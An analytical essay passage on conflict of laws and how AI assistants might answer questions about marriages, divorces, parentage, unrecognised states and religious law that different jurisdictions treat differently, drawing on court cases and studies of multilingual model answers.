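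American states generally reserve the practice of law for licensed lawyers, and federal consumer law covers what companies promise. In February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its output was as good as a lawyer's. The company had to pay $193,000 and stop claiming, without evidence, that its service performs like a lawyer.

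Developers pass part of this responsibility to operators. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) states that the company's rules don't replace legal requirements or professional duties, so an operator that follows the rules can still break the law on legal advice. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) sets extra requirements for uses that pose an elevated risk to individuals. The September 2025 version counted legal guidance among these uses and required a qualified professional to review advice before it reached a consumer.

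Local law can also restrict what an assistant may tell people. The 2025 *Model Spec* has a section on complying with applicable law, which OpenAI says may depend on where the operator and the user are. If local law requires a model to leave something out, each affected answer must state what kind of information is missing and why, without revealing it. This is sensible because a user in a country that bans discussion of its own blasphemy trials would learn that the answer is incomplete, and wouldn't mistake the omission for a gap in the law she asked about. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 revision, in explaining the purpose of the highest-ranking rules, puts more emphasis on not violating applicable laws. He considers this change a mistake.

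The models' legal skill is improving quickly. Astra for Law, a version of OpenAI's flagship model configured for legal work and offered to business customers, ranked first in an evaluation covering 24 areas of law, according to OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026). A lawyer who uses it will normally know which law to ask about, so the ranking doesn't show how a model handles a consumer who names the wrong law.

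Consumers seem ready to act on what they are told. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which a total of 288 people read legal advice written by either a language model or a lawyer. When participants didn't know the source, they were more willing to act on the model's advice. In the third experiment, participants could tell the two kinds of text apart better than chance, so the preference doesn't seem to depend on the texts being indistinguishable. The experiments measured only stated willingness to act. Still, if the woman in Freiburg reads a fluent explanation of why Swiss law doesn't let her return the album, she may well keep it.

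## Legal status that one country recognises and another does not

A couple can't choose which countries will treat them as married, whereas the parties to a contract can usually choose its law. Lawyers use the term "limping status" for a legal status that is valid in one jurisdiction but not in another. After her 1948 divorce, for example, Hava Ungar was single in Israel but still married in Italy and Hungary.

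If a user in her position asks "Am I married?", a plain yes or no will be wrong in at least one country. The assistant has to find out who needs to recognise the marriage and for what purpose.

### Two routes to a status

A court or registry can decide for itself whether someone has a status, using its own choice-of-law rules to identify the applicable law and then checking whether the person met that law's requirements. Or it can recognise a status that a foreign court or registrar has already created. In that case, it checks a few conditions, such as whether both spouses had notice of the proceedings, but not whether it would have applied the same law.

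Applying the law of a couple's nationality can lead to a different result from recognising a foreign registrar's decision. Suppose a couple's home country lets only courts grant divorces, and they divorce by agreement before a registrar in Italy, where they live. A third country that applies the law of their nationality will consider the divorce invalid. If it instead recognises the decisions of foreign registrars, it will consider the divorce valid as long as the Italian registrar had jurisdiction and both spouses agreed.

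Courts sometimes mix the recognition of foreign decisions with choice-of-law rules. Conflict of Laws' *Recognition of Italian Extrajudicial Divorces in Tunisia* (2026), a post on a specialist blog, discusses a Tunisian man who married an Albanian woman in Italy in 1996 and divorced her before an Italian registrar in 2021. In February 2026 a court in Nabeul, Tunisia, ordered the entry of the divorce in his Tunisian records. It described the divorce as a foreign decision but didn't check the conditions that Tunisia sets for foreign decisions. Instead it checked that the couple had followed Italian law, which would have mattered only if it were applying choice-of-law rules. The post agrees with the result but not the reasoning.

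The court seems to have cared most about the harm of leaving the man divorced in Italy and married in Tunisia, as he had been for more than four years. Someone in that position may be unable to remarry at home, or may remarry abroad and be considered a bigamist on returning. A former spouse may still count as an heir. The stakes are higher for children, who can lose a legal parent by crossing a border.

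A legal status can "limp", meaning that one country recognises it and another does not, even if nobody disputes the facts. This can happen because the two countries' choice-of-law rules select different laws, or because one country invokes the public policy exception. Sometimes the obstacle is only a form, as in Poland, where the civil register had no way to enter a marriage between two men until 2026.

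### From residence to the marriage register

EU law doesn't require member states to let same-sex couples marry. But it gives EU citizens the right to move between member states, and people may decide not to move if the new country won't recognise their marriage or one of their child's parents. The Court of Justice applied this reasoning to surnames in *Grunkin and Paul* (2008), holding that Germany couldn't refuse to recognise the double surname that a German boy had received in Denmark, where he was born. Four later cases extended it to other kinds of status.

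The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-673/16* (2018), known as *Coman*, concerned a Romanian man who had married an American man in Brussels. Romania would let his husband stay for only three months. In *Pancharevo* (2021), a Bulgarian woman and her British wife had a daughter in Spain, and the Spanish birth certificate named both as mothers. The authorities in Sofia refused to issue a Bulgarian birth certificate, which the girl needed for a Bulgarian identity document.

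*Mirin* (2024) concerned a transgender man with Romanian and British nationality who had changed his first name and legal gender in the United Kingdom. Romania told him to start new court proceedings before it would amend his birth certificate. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-713/23* (2025), known as *Wojewoda Mazowiecki*, concerned two Polish citizens who had married in Berlin. Poland refused to copy the marriage into its civil register, a step called transcription.

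The Court ruled against the state each time, but the duty it imposed varied.

| Case | What the state had to accept | Purpose | What the state could still refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coman* | The Brussels marriage | The American husband's right to live in Romania | To treat the couple as married for anything else |
| *Pancharevo* | The Spanish certificate naming two mothers | An identity document for the girl, if she was Bulgarian, and her right to travel and live with either mother | A Bulgarian birth certificate naming two mothers, and parentage for other purposes |
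| *Mirin* | The change of name and gender | An amended Romanian birth certificate, without new court proceedings | The ruling didn't prescribe a procedure for changes sought in Romania itself |
| *Wojewoda Mazowiecki* | The Berlin marriage | Continuing in Poland the family life the couple had built in Germany | To let same-sex couples marry in Poland, or to use transcription if another effective procedure exists |

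The *Coman* ruling was narrow. EUbusiness reports that the Court read "spouse" in the free movement directive as gender-neutral but left marriage rules to each country. The ruling would therefore let the American husband live in Bucharest, but it wouldn't make him an heir if his husband died there.

The 2025 judgment applies to more than one right. EU Law Analysis' *The Wojewoda Mazowiecki ruling* (2026) treats it as extending the earlier cases on surnames and gender identity to marriage certificates. Poland keeps some choice over the procedure, which must not make recognition "impossible or excessively difficult", according to Notes from Poland's *EU court orders Poland to recognise same-sex marriages* (2025).

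An assistant could also easily miss that the judgment, as quoted in *Inter-state recognition of same-sex marriage in EU law* (Cranmer, 2025), concerns only citizens who have used their freedom to live in another member state and "developed or consolidated a family life" there. A couple from Kraków who fly to Copenhagen for a weekend wedding may fall outside it, so the assistant should ask where they have lived as well as where they married.

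A favourable ruling from the EU Court of Justice doesn't guarantee that a child will get an identity document. After *Pancharevo*, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court refused the girl's claim in 2023. The duty to issue the document applied only to a Bulgarian child, and the court didn't consider her Bulgarian because nobody had shown that her Bulgarian mother had given birth to her.

### Poland in 2026

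Poland's Supreme Administrative Court followed the EU judgment in March 2026, and Warsaw recorded the first marriage in May. That month the government issued a regulation that changed the official forms. The regulation took effect on 23 August, according to Kryszkiewicz (2026), in *Nowe wzory aktów małżeństwa w USC. Co to oznacza dla par jednopłciowych?*.

In July, before the new forms were in use, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal held the regulation unconstitutional. Ellerton (2026), in *Poland's Constitutional Court Blocks Recognition of Same-Sex Marriage*, notes that most of the tribunal's judges took office under the previous government, whose party brought the case. According to Ancsy (2026), in *A lengyel anyakönyvi hivatalok kötelesek bejegyezni a külföldön kötött melegházasságokat*, the present government considers the tribunal improperly constituted and doesn't accept its rulings.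 The government therefore went ahead with the regulation.

The Polish government's equality commissioner warned local authorities that refusing to record foreign same-sex marriages would break the law. One mayor in a conservative region had already announced that his town would refuse, according to Notes from Poland's *Regulation on recognising foreign same-sex marriages comes into force in Poland* (2026). Registry offices made about 200 entries before the regulation took effect and another 85 in the first week after it, according to Witczak's *Transkrypcje się wloką. Zakopane ich nie wyda* (2026).

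Registering the marriage didn't settle all its legal effects. When Witczak wrote on 2 September, the finance ministry hadn't said whether these couples could file joint tax returns or how it would treat them for inheritance tax. A Polish widower can inherit a flat tax-free if he reports it in time, while someone unrelated to the deceased pays up to 20%. On a flat worth 800,000 złoty, the difference is nearly 160,000 złoty.

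Notes from Poland published *Poland has begun paying benefits to same-sex couples who married abroad* (2026) later that month and *Poland extends tax rights to same-sex couples with foreign marriages* (2026) three days after that. The prime minister had meanwhile ruled out any move towards adoption by same-sex couples. An assistant that learned the legal position in August would have been out of date within weeks, and "Poland recognises your marriage" would have been an incomplete answer at any point in the year.

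### Divorces without a court

Whether a country recognises a foreign divorce often depends on how the spouses obtained it. In many countries a Muslim husband can end his marriage by declaring that he divorces his wife, a procedure called talaq. The formalities vary; Pakistan, for example, requires him to notify a local council and his wife.

*Talaq Divorce Cases in the United States* (2026), a survey on the Conflict of Laws blog, covers four cases, three of them from the summer and early autumn of 2026. No uniform statute governs when American states recognise a foreign divorce, so their courts rely on comity. Under an 1895 Supreme Court judgment, they ask whether the foreign court was competent, whether the defendant had notice and a fair hearing, and whether there was fraud. They can also refuse recognition on public policy grounds.

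In *Aleem v. Aleem* (2008), a husband living in Maryland went to the Pakistani embassy in Washington and signed a document stating three times that he divorced his wife. Maryland's highest court refused to recognise the divorce, whether or not it was valid in Pakistan, because only a husband could use the process and it gave the wife no procedural protection and no equitable share of the couple's property.

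In *Ali v. Osman*, a wife filed for divorce in North Dakota in 2024. Her husband replied that he had already divorced her during a trip to Sudan in 2022, and produced a certificate. She had not known about the divorce, and neither of them lived in Sudan. The state's Supreme Court upheld the refusal to recognise the Sudanese divorce.

The husband in *Azhar v. Choudhri* had lived in Houston since childhood. In 2012 he sent his wife back to Pakistan, supposedly to renew her visa, and the next year he divorced her there. The only notice appeared in a small local newspaper five days beforehand, and she didn't learn of the divorce until 2015. Two Texas courts recognised the divorce, which left her with none of the couple's property. In September 2026 the Texas Supreme Court unanimously reversed their decisions because the husband had made no real attempt to tell her.

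The Maryland court objected to talaq itself, so it probably would have refused to recognise Mr Aleem's divorce even if his wife had received better notice. The Texas court based its judgment on inadequate notice, which leaves open what it would do if a wife had been properly notified and had taken part.

Refusing to recognise a divorce can also hurt the wife. In *Adewale v. Adewale*, a Pennsylvania court had ordered a man to pay alimony to a wohe had married in Lagos in 2011. He then discovered that she had married someone else in 2001. She argued that her first husband had divorced her by talaq in 2006. The court rejected this argument, saying that only a Muslim husband can pronounce talaq and that her first husband had converted to Christianity in 1980. Her second marriage was therefore void, and she lost the alimony.

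English judges have some discretion over whether to recognise an overseas divorce when notice was poor. In the Family Court's *Q v Q (recognition of overseas divorce)* (2025), a wife had divorced her husband in Pakistan without giving him sufficient notice, which the judge considered "deceitful and unfair". But the husband had destroyed the marriage certificate, which frustrated her attempt to divorce him in England. The judge concluded that public policy weighed against refusing to recognise the divorce, according to the Financial Remedies Journal.

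In Türkiye only a court can grant a divorce, but the civil registry can record some foreign divorces that no court granted. Conflict of Laws' *Recognition under Article 27/A of the Law on Civil Registry Services* sets out the conditions. The foreign decision must be final, come from a competent court or administrative authority, and not be manifestly contrary to Turkish public policy. No court case about it can be pending or have been dismissed. If the registry refuses, the applicant can go to court.

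A divorce granted by an Italian registrar could meet that test, but a husband's private declaration doesn't come from an authority, so it's hard to see what the registry could record. The Turkish article *Yabancılık Unsuru Taşıyan Boşanmaların Şekli* argues that a foreign non-judicial divorce that followed the forms of the applicable law has legal effect in Türkiye without recognition, just as a foreign marriage does. It concedes that Turkish officials can't act on such a divorce in practice and asks for a new procedure. On this view, a person could be divorced under Turkish law and still appear as married on every Turkish document.

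Tunisian courts seem to care more about consent. They have become fairly tolerant of divorces by agreement from France and Japan, but generally still refuse to recognise extrajudicial divorces from other Arab countries, even when the wife asks them to. The post on the Nabeul case links this to Tunisia's policy, since independence, of moving away from unilateral divorce. The policy is meant to protect women, but it doesn't help a wife who wants her divorce recognised so that she can remarry.

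If a user mentions a foreign divorce, an assistant should ask who granted it, where the spouses were living, and whether both knew about it at the time. If the answers suggest that one country may not recognise the divorce, the assistant can often suggest a course that works in both, such as getting a second divorce where the user lives before remarrying there.

### A mother in Spain

Parenthood can also be recognised in one country but not another, sometimes leaving a person with a parent's duties but not the usual rights. The Conflict of Laws blog also discusses a Spanish man who had a child through a surrogate in Mexico, using his own sperm and a donor's egg. Spanish law treats the woman who gives birth as the mother, regardless of the surrogacy contract. In April 2026 a court in Alicante ordered the surrogate to pay €150 a month in child support, although it gave the father sole custody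 and denied her any contact with the child.

Under Mexican law, which varies by state, the father may well be the child's only parent. A Mexican court asked to collect the €150 might therefore refuse, and the father has reportedly said he won't try to collect it there. If the surrogate asked an assistant, "Am I this child's mother?", it would have to answer separately for Spain and for her own state in Mexico. For Spain, it would also have to distinguish the duty to pay from the right to see the child.

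### Marriages in places that aren't recognised as states

In the High Court of Justice case *MM v NA (Declaration as to Marital Status)* (2020), a couple living in England needed to know whether they were married. MM, a Dutch hospital worker, had married NA in March 2013 in Hargeisa, the capital of Somaliland, which declared its independence from Somalia in 1991. The British government didn't recognise Somaliland as a state, and the marriage was too doubtful to rely on. The couple were happy to marry again in an English register office, but the registrar refused because they might already be married.

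The judge, Mrs Justice Roberts, first asked whether the couple were validly married under Somaliland's law. An expert from Hargeisa confirmed that they were. She then had to decide whether an English court could take that law into account.

The difficulty was the "one voice" doctrine, under which the courts and the government must agree on which states exist. English courts therefore generally disregard the acts of an unrecognised state's government. Applied without exception, this rule would mean that nobody in such a state could marry or divorce. Lord Donaldson warned in an earlier case against treating its inhabitants as "outlaws".

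The best-known exception comes from the International Court of Justice's 1971 opinion on Namibia. South Africa was occupying the territory illegally, and the court held that its official acts there were invalid. But the court made an exception for acts such as registering births, deaths and marriages, because ignoring such acts would only harm the inhabitants. The European Court of Human Rights later observed that "life goes on in the territory concerned for its inhabitants" and applied the same idea to Northern Cyprus.

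English judges reached a similar result over Northern Cyprus, which broke away after the Turkish invasion of 1974 and which only Türkiye recognises. In 2000 a judge refused to recognise a divorce from there. In *Emin v. Yeldag*, reported in 2002, Mr Justice Sumner disagreed and recognised one. The wife wanted this because she could ask an English court for financial provision after a foreign divorce only if the divorce was valid. Sumner relied partly on a statute that allows for countries with more than one legal system. He also accepted a general exception for private and family matters, as long as the result never contradicted British foreign policy.

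Roberts followed him and declared MM and NA married. A Foreign Office official had told her that recognising a Somaliland marriage wouldn't imply closer political relations. In 2000 Hong Kong's highest court had similarly given effect to a Taiwanese bankruptcy order, explaining that "none of it involves recognizing any unrecognized entity".

The exception has limits. In 2009 an English court refused to extend it to Northern Cyprus's rules on international flights, because aviation is a public matter and not part of people's private affairs. In *Adams v Adams* (1971), a woman couldn't remarry in England because the judge who granted her divorce in Rhodesia held office under a rebel government. Roberts distinguished that case on the ground that Parliament had reserved the power to make law for Rhodesia, whereas Britain had only withheld recognition from Somaliland.

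The jurist F. A. Mann argued that if a government refuses to recognise a state, its courts undermine that policy by giving the state's acts even limited effect, and the lawful government may reasonably take offence. He expected the hardship to individuals to be rare and temporary. That expectation looks weak now, because Northern Cyprus declared independence in 1983 and most countries still do not recognise it. His point about the lawful government is stronger, and it helps explain why English judges ask the Foreign Office before they rule.

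### Testing models on disputed territory

People ask assistants directly about the status of disputed territories, often from opposite sides of the dispute. In *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2024), Li, Haider and Callison-Burch tested how the language of a question affects a model's answer. Their dataset, BorderLines, has multiple-choice questions about who owns each of 251 disputed territories, written in the languages of the countries that claim it, 49 languages in all. For example, a model might be asked in Chinese, Tagalog and Vietnamese who owns the Spratly Islands. The models often gave different answers in different languages, and changing the prompt could also change the answers.

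A 2025 successor by Li and colleagues, *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, tested models that look up documents before answering, as many assistants now do. It paired the disputes with Wikipedia articles in the same 49 languages. Models given articles in several languages answered more consistently, and with less bias towards one claimant, than models given articles only in the language of the question. This suggests that an assistant searching the web to answer a question in Vietnamese about the Spratlys should also read pages in other languages.

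Both studies used models that are now well out of date, so they don't show how often current assistants change which claimant they pick. The multiple-choice format also makes a model pick one claimant even if it would normally explain the dispute. Wang and Suresh similarly found the strongest American default when they demanded a single answer. A consistent model could still be wrong, for instance if it assigned every disputed island to the same claimant in all 49 languages.

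### Naming the authority and the purpose

The advice to answer for the authority that will decide holds for status too, but several authorities may each decide for a different purpose, so the answer should name both the authority and the purpose. This is again an inference. Suppose two Polish men who lived and married in Berlin have moved to Kraków, and in December 2026 one of them asks, "Am I married?" The assistant could answer:

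"Germany treats you as married. Polish registry offices have had to record marriages like yours since 23 August 2026, but some towns have said they won't, and Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the change in July. Poland has begun paying benefits to couples like you and has given them some tax rights, but the government has ruled out adoption. What do you need the marriage recognised for?"

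The last question matters because the man may only want to know whether he can visit his husband in hospital, and then he wouldn't need most of the answer. If he had asked about a joint tax return, the assistant could have started with the tax office's position.

An AI can answer "Is Northern Cyprus a country?" in the same way: "Türkiye recognises it as a state. Other countries and the United Nations treat it as part of the Republic of Cyprus, but a Turkish Cypriot administration governs it, and Turkish troops are stationed there." This is enough for a student, but someone who divorced there also needs to know that an English court can accept the divorce.

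Someone who wants to buy a house in Northern Cyprus needs a warning that English courts may not accept the title. David and Linda Orams, a British couple, built a villa in the north on land that belonged to a Greek Cypriot who had fled in 1974. A court in the south ordered them to demolish it and return the land, and in 2010 the English Court of Appeal enforced that judgment against them in England. A user who learned only that English courts accept Northern Cypriot divorces might assume they accept its property deeds as well.

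### Whether such answers are evasive

One objection is that statehood is a fact, so listing governments' opinions doesn't answer the question. Under the Montevideo Convention of 1933, a state needs a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states. On that view, a place can be a state even if nobody recognises it. Some lawyers disagree and hold that recognition is part of what makes a state.

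The objection has some force, and an assistant can address it by including the facts. If a user asks whether Taiwan is a country, the assistant should say that Taiwan has its own elected government, army, courts and currency, that China claims it, and that only about a dozen states formally recognise it. The user can then apply either theory. An answer that mentioned only the dozen states would omit most of the facts that lead people to ask the question.

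Attribution can also make a weak claim look as good as a strong one. "Russia considers Crimea Russian and Ukraine considers it Ukrainian" is accurate, but it omits that Russia seized the territory by force and that the UN General Assembly rejected the annexation in 2014 by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions. The assistant should say who holds each view and on what basis. It can be both clear and tactful, as the judges in the Namibia case were when they called South Africa's presence illegal but still told other states to accept the marriage certificates.

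The moral version of the objection is harder to answer. A man whose marriage Poland wouldn't record for seven years may be asking whether his marriage is real, and a list of registry rules can sound as if the answer partly depends on a registry clerk in Zakopane. The assistant can avoid this by writing "Poland didn't record your marriage" instead of "you weren't married". Whether Poland ought to recognise the marriage is a moral question, and any country's law is at most part of the answer. The objection is valid against an assistant that answers the legal question when the user has clearly asked the moral one.

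An English judge settles these questions by adopting the government's position, so that the courts and the government speak with one voice. An assistant can't do the same because it has no government. Using the American list of recognised states for everyone would repeat the default that Wang and Suresh measured, and using the list of each user's own government would reproduce the inconsistency that BorderLines was built to detect. The assistant may reasonably choose which facts to put first according to what the user needs, but each statement should remain true when translated. For example, "Vietnam claims the Spratly Islands" is true whether the reader is in Hanoi, Manila or Beijing.

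## Religious, customary and other non-state law

A Jewish woman in Manchester who has divorced in an English court is single under English law. Under Jewish law she stays married until her husband gives her a *get*, a religious divorce like the one Hava Ungar obtained in Italy. If she asks an assistant whether she can remarry, the answer depends on whether she means in a register office or in an Orthodox synagogue. Germany and Poland can also disagree about a marriage, but each governs its own territory. English and Jewish law can both apply to her in the same place, so an assistant can't tell from her location which one she is asking about.

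State law is only one of the legal orders people live under. Others include religious law, the customs of an ethnic group, and rules that traders have worked out among themselves.

### Weak and strong pluralism

In *What Is Legal Pluralism?* (1986), the legal scholar John Griffiths called pluralism "weak" when the state itself assigns different laws to different groups. Lebanon, for example, leaves marriage and divorce to the law of its recognised religious communities. Pluralism is "strong" when people follow another legal order whether or not the state approves. English law gives rabbis no power to end a marriage, but many Orthodox Jews wouldn't remarry without a *get*, a religious bill of divorce. Griffiths thought weak pluralism was hardly plural, since the state still decides what counts as law.

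An assistant can use the distinction to work out what happens to someone who breaks a rule. In Lebanon a state authority may refuse to register the marriage, while in Manchester the rabbi will refuse to conduct the wedding and the woman's family might not attend.

Shahar, in *State, Society and the Relations Between Them*, objects that Griffiths treats the state as a single block, clearly separate from society. The Manchester example supports this objection, because English judges can delay a civil divorce until the couple have also divorced under Jewish law. An assistant therefore shouldn't infer from the lack of religious courts in England that English law ignores the *get*.

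### Managing the overlap

Berman argues in *Global Legal Pluralism* that conflicts between overlapping legal orders are unavoidable and sometimes useful, because they bring in ideas that a single order would miss. One of his examples is a French court's ruling in 2000 against Yahoo, whose auction site let users in France buy Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo replied that the American constitution protected the material. Berman thinks asking where the sale took place doesn't help, because it was both in France and not in France.

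He recommends procedures for living with such conflicts rather than trying to eliminate them. The table lists eight, and some of the examples are not his.

| Mechanism | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dialectical interaction | Courts respond to rulings that don't strictly bind them | An Oklahoma court halted an execution after an international court found that the United States had breached a treaty |
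| Margin of appreciation | An international court leaves states some latitude | European states differ on religious symbols in schools |
| Limited autonomy | A group governs some of its own affairs | Lebanon's religious family courts |
| Subsidiarity | The most local body that can do the job decides | The EU leaves a matter to its members if they can handle it adequately |
| Jurisdictional redundancy | More than one court can hear the same matter | American state and federal courts can both try some crimes |
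| Hybrid participation | People from two systems decide together | Local and international judges sat on Sierra Leone's war crimes court |
| Mutual recognition | Each system accepts what the other has approved | Goods on lawful sale in one EU country can generally be sold in another |
| Safe harbour | A firm that follows agreed rules counts as complying | An EU–US scheme for personal data, which the EU's Court of Justice struck down in 2015 |

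Berman's ninth proposal is a form of conflict of laws more open to the norms of non-state communities. If a court can't defer to another community's rule, for instance because the rule is violent or repressive, he wants the court at least to explain why.

In *Global Legal Pluralism and Conflict of Laws*, Michaels discusses a later version of this work and points out that Berman offers no concrete rules, because he cares more about general openness to deference than about settling particular conflicts. The criticism seems fair, because a judge could accept everything in the table and still not know whether to order Yahoo to block French users.

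### Why conflict of laws might fit

Michaels thinks conflict of laws can do better than the alternatives. A legal system can rank its own rules, so that a later statute displaces an earlier one or a constitution overrides a statute. Those rankings assume a common lawmaker, which English law and Jewish law don't have. Appealing to a higher law, such as international law, leaves open who accepts it as higher. Dialogue between institutions may end without agreement, and the stronger side may get its way.

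Conflict of laws needs no common lawmaker, because each legal system has its own rules for how to treat the others. A French judge can apply a Palestinian rule without settling what law is. She only has to decide whether French law should recognise that rule for the issue in front of her. Her decision binds nobody outside France and leaves open whether Palestinian law deserves recognition for other purposes.

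Michaels also values the field's technical character. Two communities that disagree about marriage have no common legislature to settle the question, but a court can decide a narrower one, such as whether a ceremony met the formal requirements of the place where it happened. Both sides may accept that decision more readily than a ruling on whose idea of marriage is right.

### The Kadi case

Michaels tests the argument on the case of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman. The United Nations Security Council had required states to freeze the assets of people it linked to al-Qaeda or the Taliban, and gave those on its list no way to contest their inclusion. The European Union carried out the freeze through its own regulation, which Kadi challenged in the EU courts as a breach of his rights.

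In 2005 the Court of First Instance treated the Security Council's decision as superior and refused to review the regulation against European rights. Advocate General Maduro, who advised the higher court, proposed deferring to the Security Council only as long as it respected fundamental rights. In 2008 the European Court of Justice gave priority to EU law and annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi.

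International lawyers usually discuss these positions as theories about whether international and domestic law form one system. Michaels instead compares them with ways courts treat foreign law. The Court of First Instance behaved like a court that defers completely to foreign law, and the Court of Justice like one that applies only forum law. Maduro's proposal resembles a choice-of-law rule with a public policy exception.

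Michaels likes Maduro's position best but finds it crude. He suggests the court could have borrowed the old distinction between substance and procedure. The Security Council would decide who is listed and what follows from that, while EU law would decide how someone can challenge a listing. The court could also have used something like renvoi, since the Security Council typically leaves implementation to states. European public policy would remain as a last barrier.

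The split between substance and procedure works only until a hearing goes in Kadi's favour. If a European court finds no evidence against him, it must either keep his assets frozen or overrule the Security Council on who belongs on the list. In 2009 the Security Council created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the list, and in 2012 it removed Kadi. If pressure from the European courts contributed to these steps, as many lawyers believe, the case also supports Berman's view that unresolved conflict can be productive.

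### Two objections

Critics say technical language hides political choices. A judge who classifies a dispute as "procedure" may appear to follow a neutral rule while deciding which community's values prevail. Michaels accepts that naive lawyers can use legal technique in this way. But he thinks a court can treat a political question *as if* it were technical while everyone remembers that it isn't, much as a teacher treats a chalk mark as a geometrical point. That answer is reasonable for lawyers who know the convention, but the woman in Manchester may not, so an assistant should tell her plainly whose rule it is applying.

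The other objection is that a non-state order may have gaps. A choice-of-law rule might select the law of a community that has no accident law, or of one whose members would have to discuss a new problem before anyone could say what their custom requires. Michaels concedes the difficulty but replies that conflict of laws dealt with non-state law long before modern states existed, and that a court needs only the rule for the issue at hand, not a complete system. But English and French judges have found that even one rule can be hard to determine.

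### Choosing religious law in a contract

In *Shamil Bank v Beximco* (2004), companies in Bangladesh had obtained finance from an Islamic bank in Bahrain and failed to pay. The parties had chosen English law to govern the contracts, "subject to the principles of the Glorious Sharia'a". The companies argued that they owed nothing because the deals were really loans at interest, which Islamic law forbids.

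The English Court of Appeal ruled for the bank. The Rome Convention, which applied before Rome I, let parties choose only the law of a country, and Islamic law isn't the law of a country. Parties can still write specific religious rules into a contract as terms, just as they can copy a clause from a foreign code. But this clause didn't identify any rules, and Muslim scholars disagree about many of them. The judges also doubted that the parties had wanted an English court to settle religious disputes.

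The French Cour de cassation reached a similar conclusion on 11 February 2026. EAPIL's *French Supreme Court Rules Rome I Forbids Application of Religious Law* (2026) describes the dispute. Two investors borrowed money for a summer resort for Jewish children in Normandy, fell out, and went to a rabbinical tribunal. The tribunal ruled that if they continued the project, the one managing the resort would repay the loan and pay the taxes but owe no rent. If they ended it, they were to separate under *gad ve-igud*, a Talmudic procedure much like a clause requiring one co-owner to buy the other out or sell.

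Five years later, with the loan repaid, the other investor demanded rent and eventually sued in the French courts. The Rouen Court of Appeal treated the award as binding. Since the award didn't explain the procedure, the court heard rabbis as expert witnesses. The Cour de cassation raised Rome I on its own initiative and set the decision aside, because the Rouen court had applied a rule that wasn't part of any state's law.

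EAPIL considers the ruling wrong. Recital 13 of Rome I expressly allows parties to incorporate non-state rules into a contract by reference. On this view, the court should have asked whether French law on co-owned property lets the parties agree otherwise and, if so, enforced the Jewish procedure as a term of their agreement. EAPIL's *French Supreme Court Rules on the Application of Anational Norms* (2023) had already similarly criticised the Cour de cassation for making a sweeping declaration about the UNIDROIT Principles, a private set of model contract rules, when narrower grounds would have led to the same result.

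Pinsent Masons' *French Supreme Court rejects religious law as governing law* is more sympathetic to the outcome. French courts had generally required parties to reproduce a religious rule in full, and this award had only named one. A judge who has to ask rabbis what a rule means also comes uncomfortably close to interpreting religious law, which is hard to reconcile with French secularism. The law firm is unsure whether the ruling affects only vague references to religious rules or also threatens Islamic finance and other businesses that write such rules into their contracts.

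Based on both cases, an assistant can advise a user who wants a contract to follow religious rules to choose a state's law to govern it and spell out each religious rule as a term. For example, a judge could enforce this term without calling a rabbi to testify: "If we separate, either of us may name a price, and the other must buy or sell at that price."

### Which version of a custom?

A court in a country that applies religious law to family matters still has to find out what that law is. Elbalti (2026), in *Bahraini Supreme Court Accepts the Applicability of “Foreign” Jewish Customs*, discusses an inheritance dispute that seems to have involved only Bahraini Jews. The lower courts divided a man's estate equally between his brother and his nephew, relying on a chapter of the Torah under which his sisters got nothing. The sisters argued that Jewish communities elsewhere now let women inherit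 equally. As a fallback, they asked the court to apply Islamic law, which would have given them at least some of the estate.

Suppose there were three sisters and the estate was worth 300,000 dinars.

| Rule | Brother | Nephew | Each sister |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Torah, as the lower courts read it | 150,000 | 150,000 | 0 |
| Equal shares, as the sisters claimed | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Islamic law | 120,000 | 0 | 60,000 |

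Bahrain has no statute on inheritance among its non-Muslim citizens, so judges apply the custom of the religious community under the civil code. In December 2025 the Supreme Court held that if no local custom exists, judges may apply a foreign one. Members of the religion must follow that custom and regard it as binding, and it must not conflict with Bahraini public policy. The court sent the case back because nobody had checked whether such a custom existed. Elbalti expects a custom of equal shares to pass the public policy test, since courts in the region have generally accepted that non-Muslims may depart from Islamic inheritance rules.

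In *Mayelane v Ngwenyama* (2013), South Africa's Constitutional Court considered a widow's claim that her husband's second marriage was invalid because she had never agreed to it. The judges asked for evidence of how Tsonga people actually practised their custom, and the witnesses disagreed. The majority decided that a further marriage needed the first wife's consent, relying partly on the constitution's guarantee of equality.

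Both cases point to a risk with language models, which are trained on far more scripture and commentary than accounts of a small community's current practice. An assistant asked about Jewish inheritance could easily repeat the mistake of the lower courts in Bahrain. It should say whether it is describing an old text or current practice, and that a local religious authority may be better informed.

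### Who belongs to the community?

In *Molla Sali v Greece* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights considered a case in which a state applied religious law to someone who didn't want it. Chatitze Molla Sali's husband, a member of the Muslim minority in Western Thrace, left her everything in a will made before a notary under the Greek civil code. After he died in 2008, his two sisters claimed three quarters of the estate. Greece's highest civil court agreed with them that the will had no effect because Islamic law governed Muslim inheritances in the region, under arrangements dating from treaties after the First World War.

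The European judges unanimously found discrimination, because the widow of a non-Muslim would have kept the whole estate. They held that a state has no duty to create a special legal regime for a religious minority. If it does, it can't stop members of that minority from choosing the ordinary law, because people have a right to decide whether to be treated as part of a minority. Greece had already made the use of Islamic law optional in January 2018, but the change came too late to help this widow.

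Although her husband was a Muslim, he had chosen the civil code for his will. An assistant that inferred from his religion that Islamic inheritance law applied would have made the same mistake as the Greek court, with less information about him.

### An inheritance in Leicester

Suppose an unmarried man in Leicester has £180,000 in savings. His parents are dead, and his closest relatives are a brother and the paternal grandfather who raised him. He writes, "I'm a Hanafi Muslim. Who gets my money if I die?"

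The Hanafis are one of the four main Sunni schools of law, with the Malikis, Shafi'is and Hanbalis. The schools agree on most inheritance questions, but they disagree about whether a grandfather excludes brothers from inheriting. The prevailing Hanafi view is that he does, as a father would, while the other schools let him and the brothers share.

| Rule | Grandfather | Brother |
|---|---|---|
| Hanafi school, prevailing view | £180,000 | Nothing |
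| Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali schools | £90,000 | £90,000 |
| English law if he leaves no will | Nothing | £180,000 |

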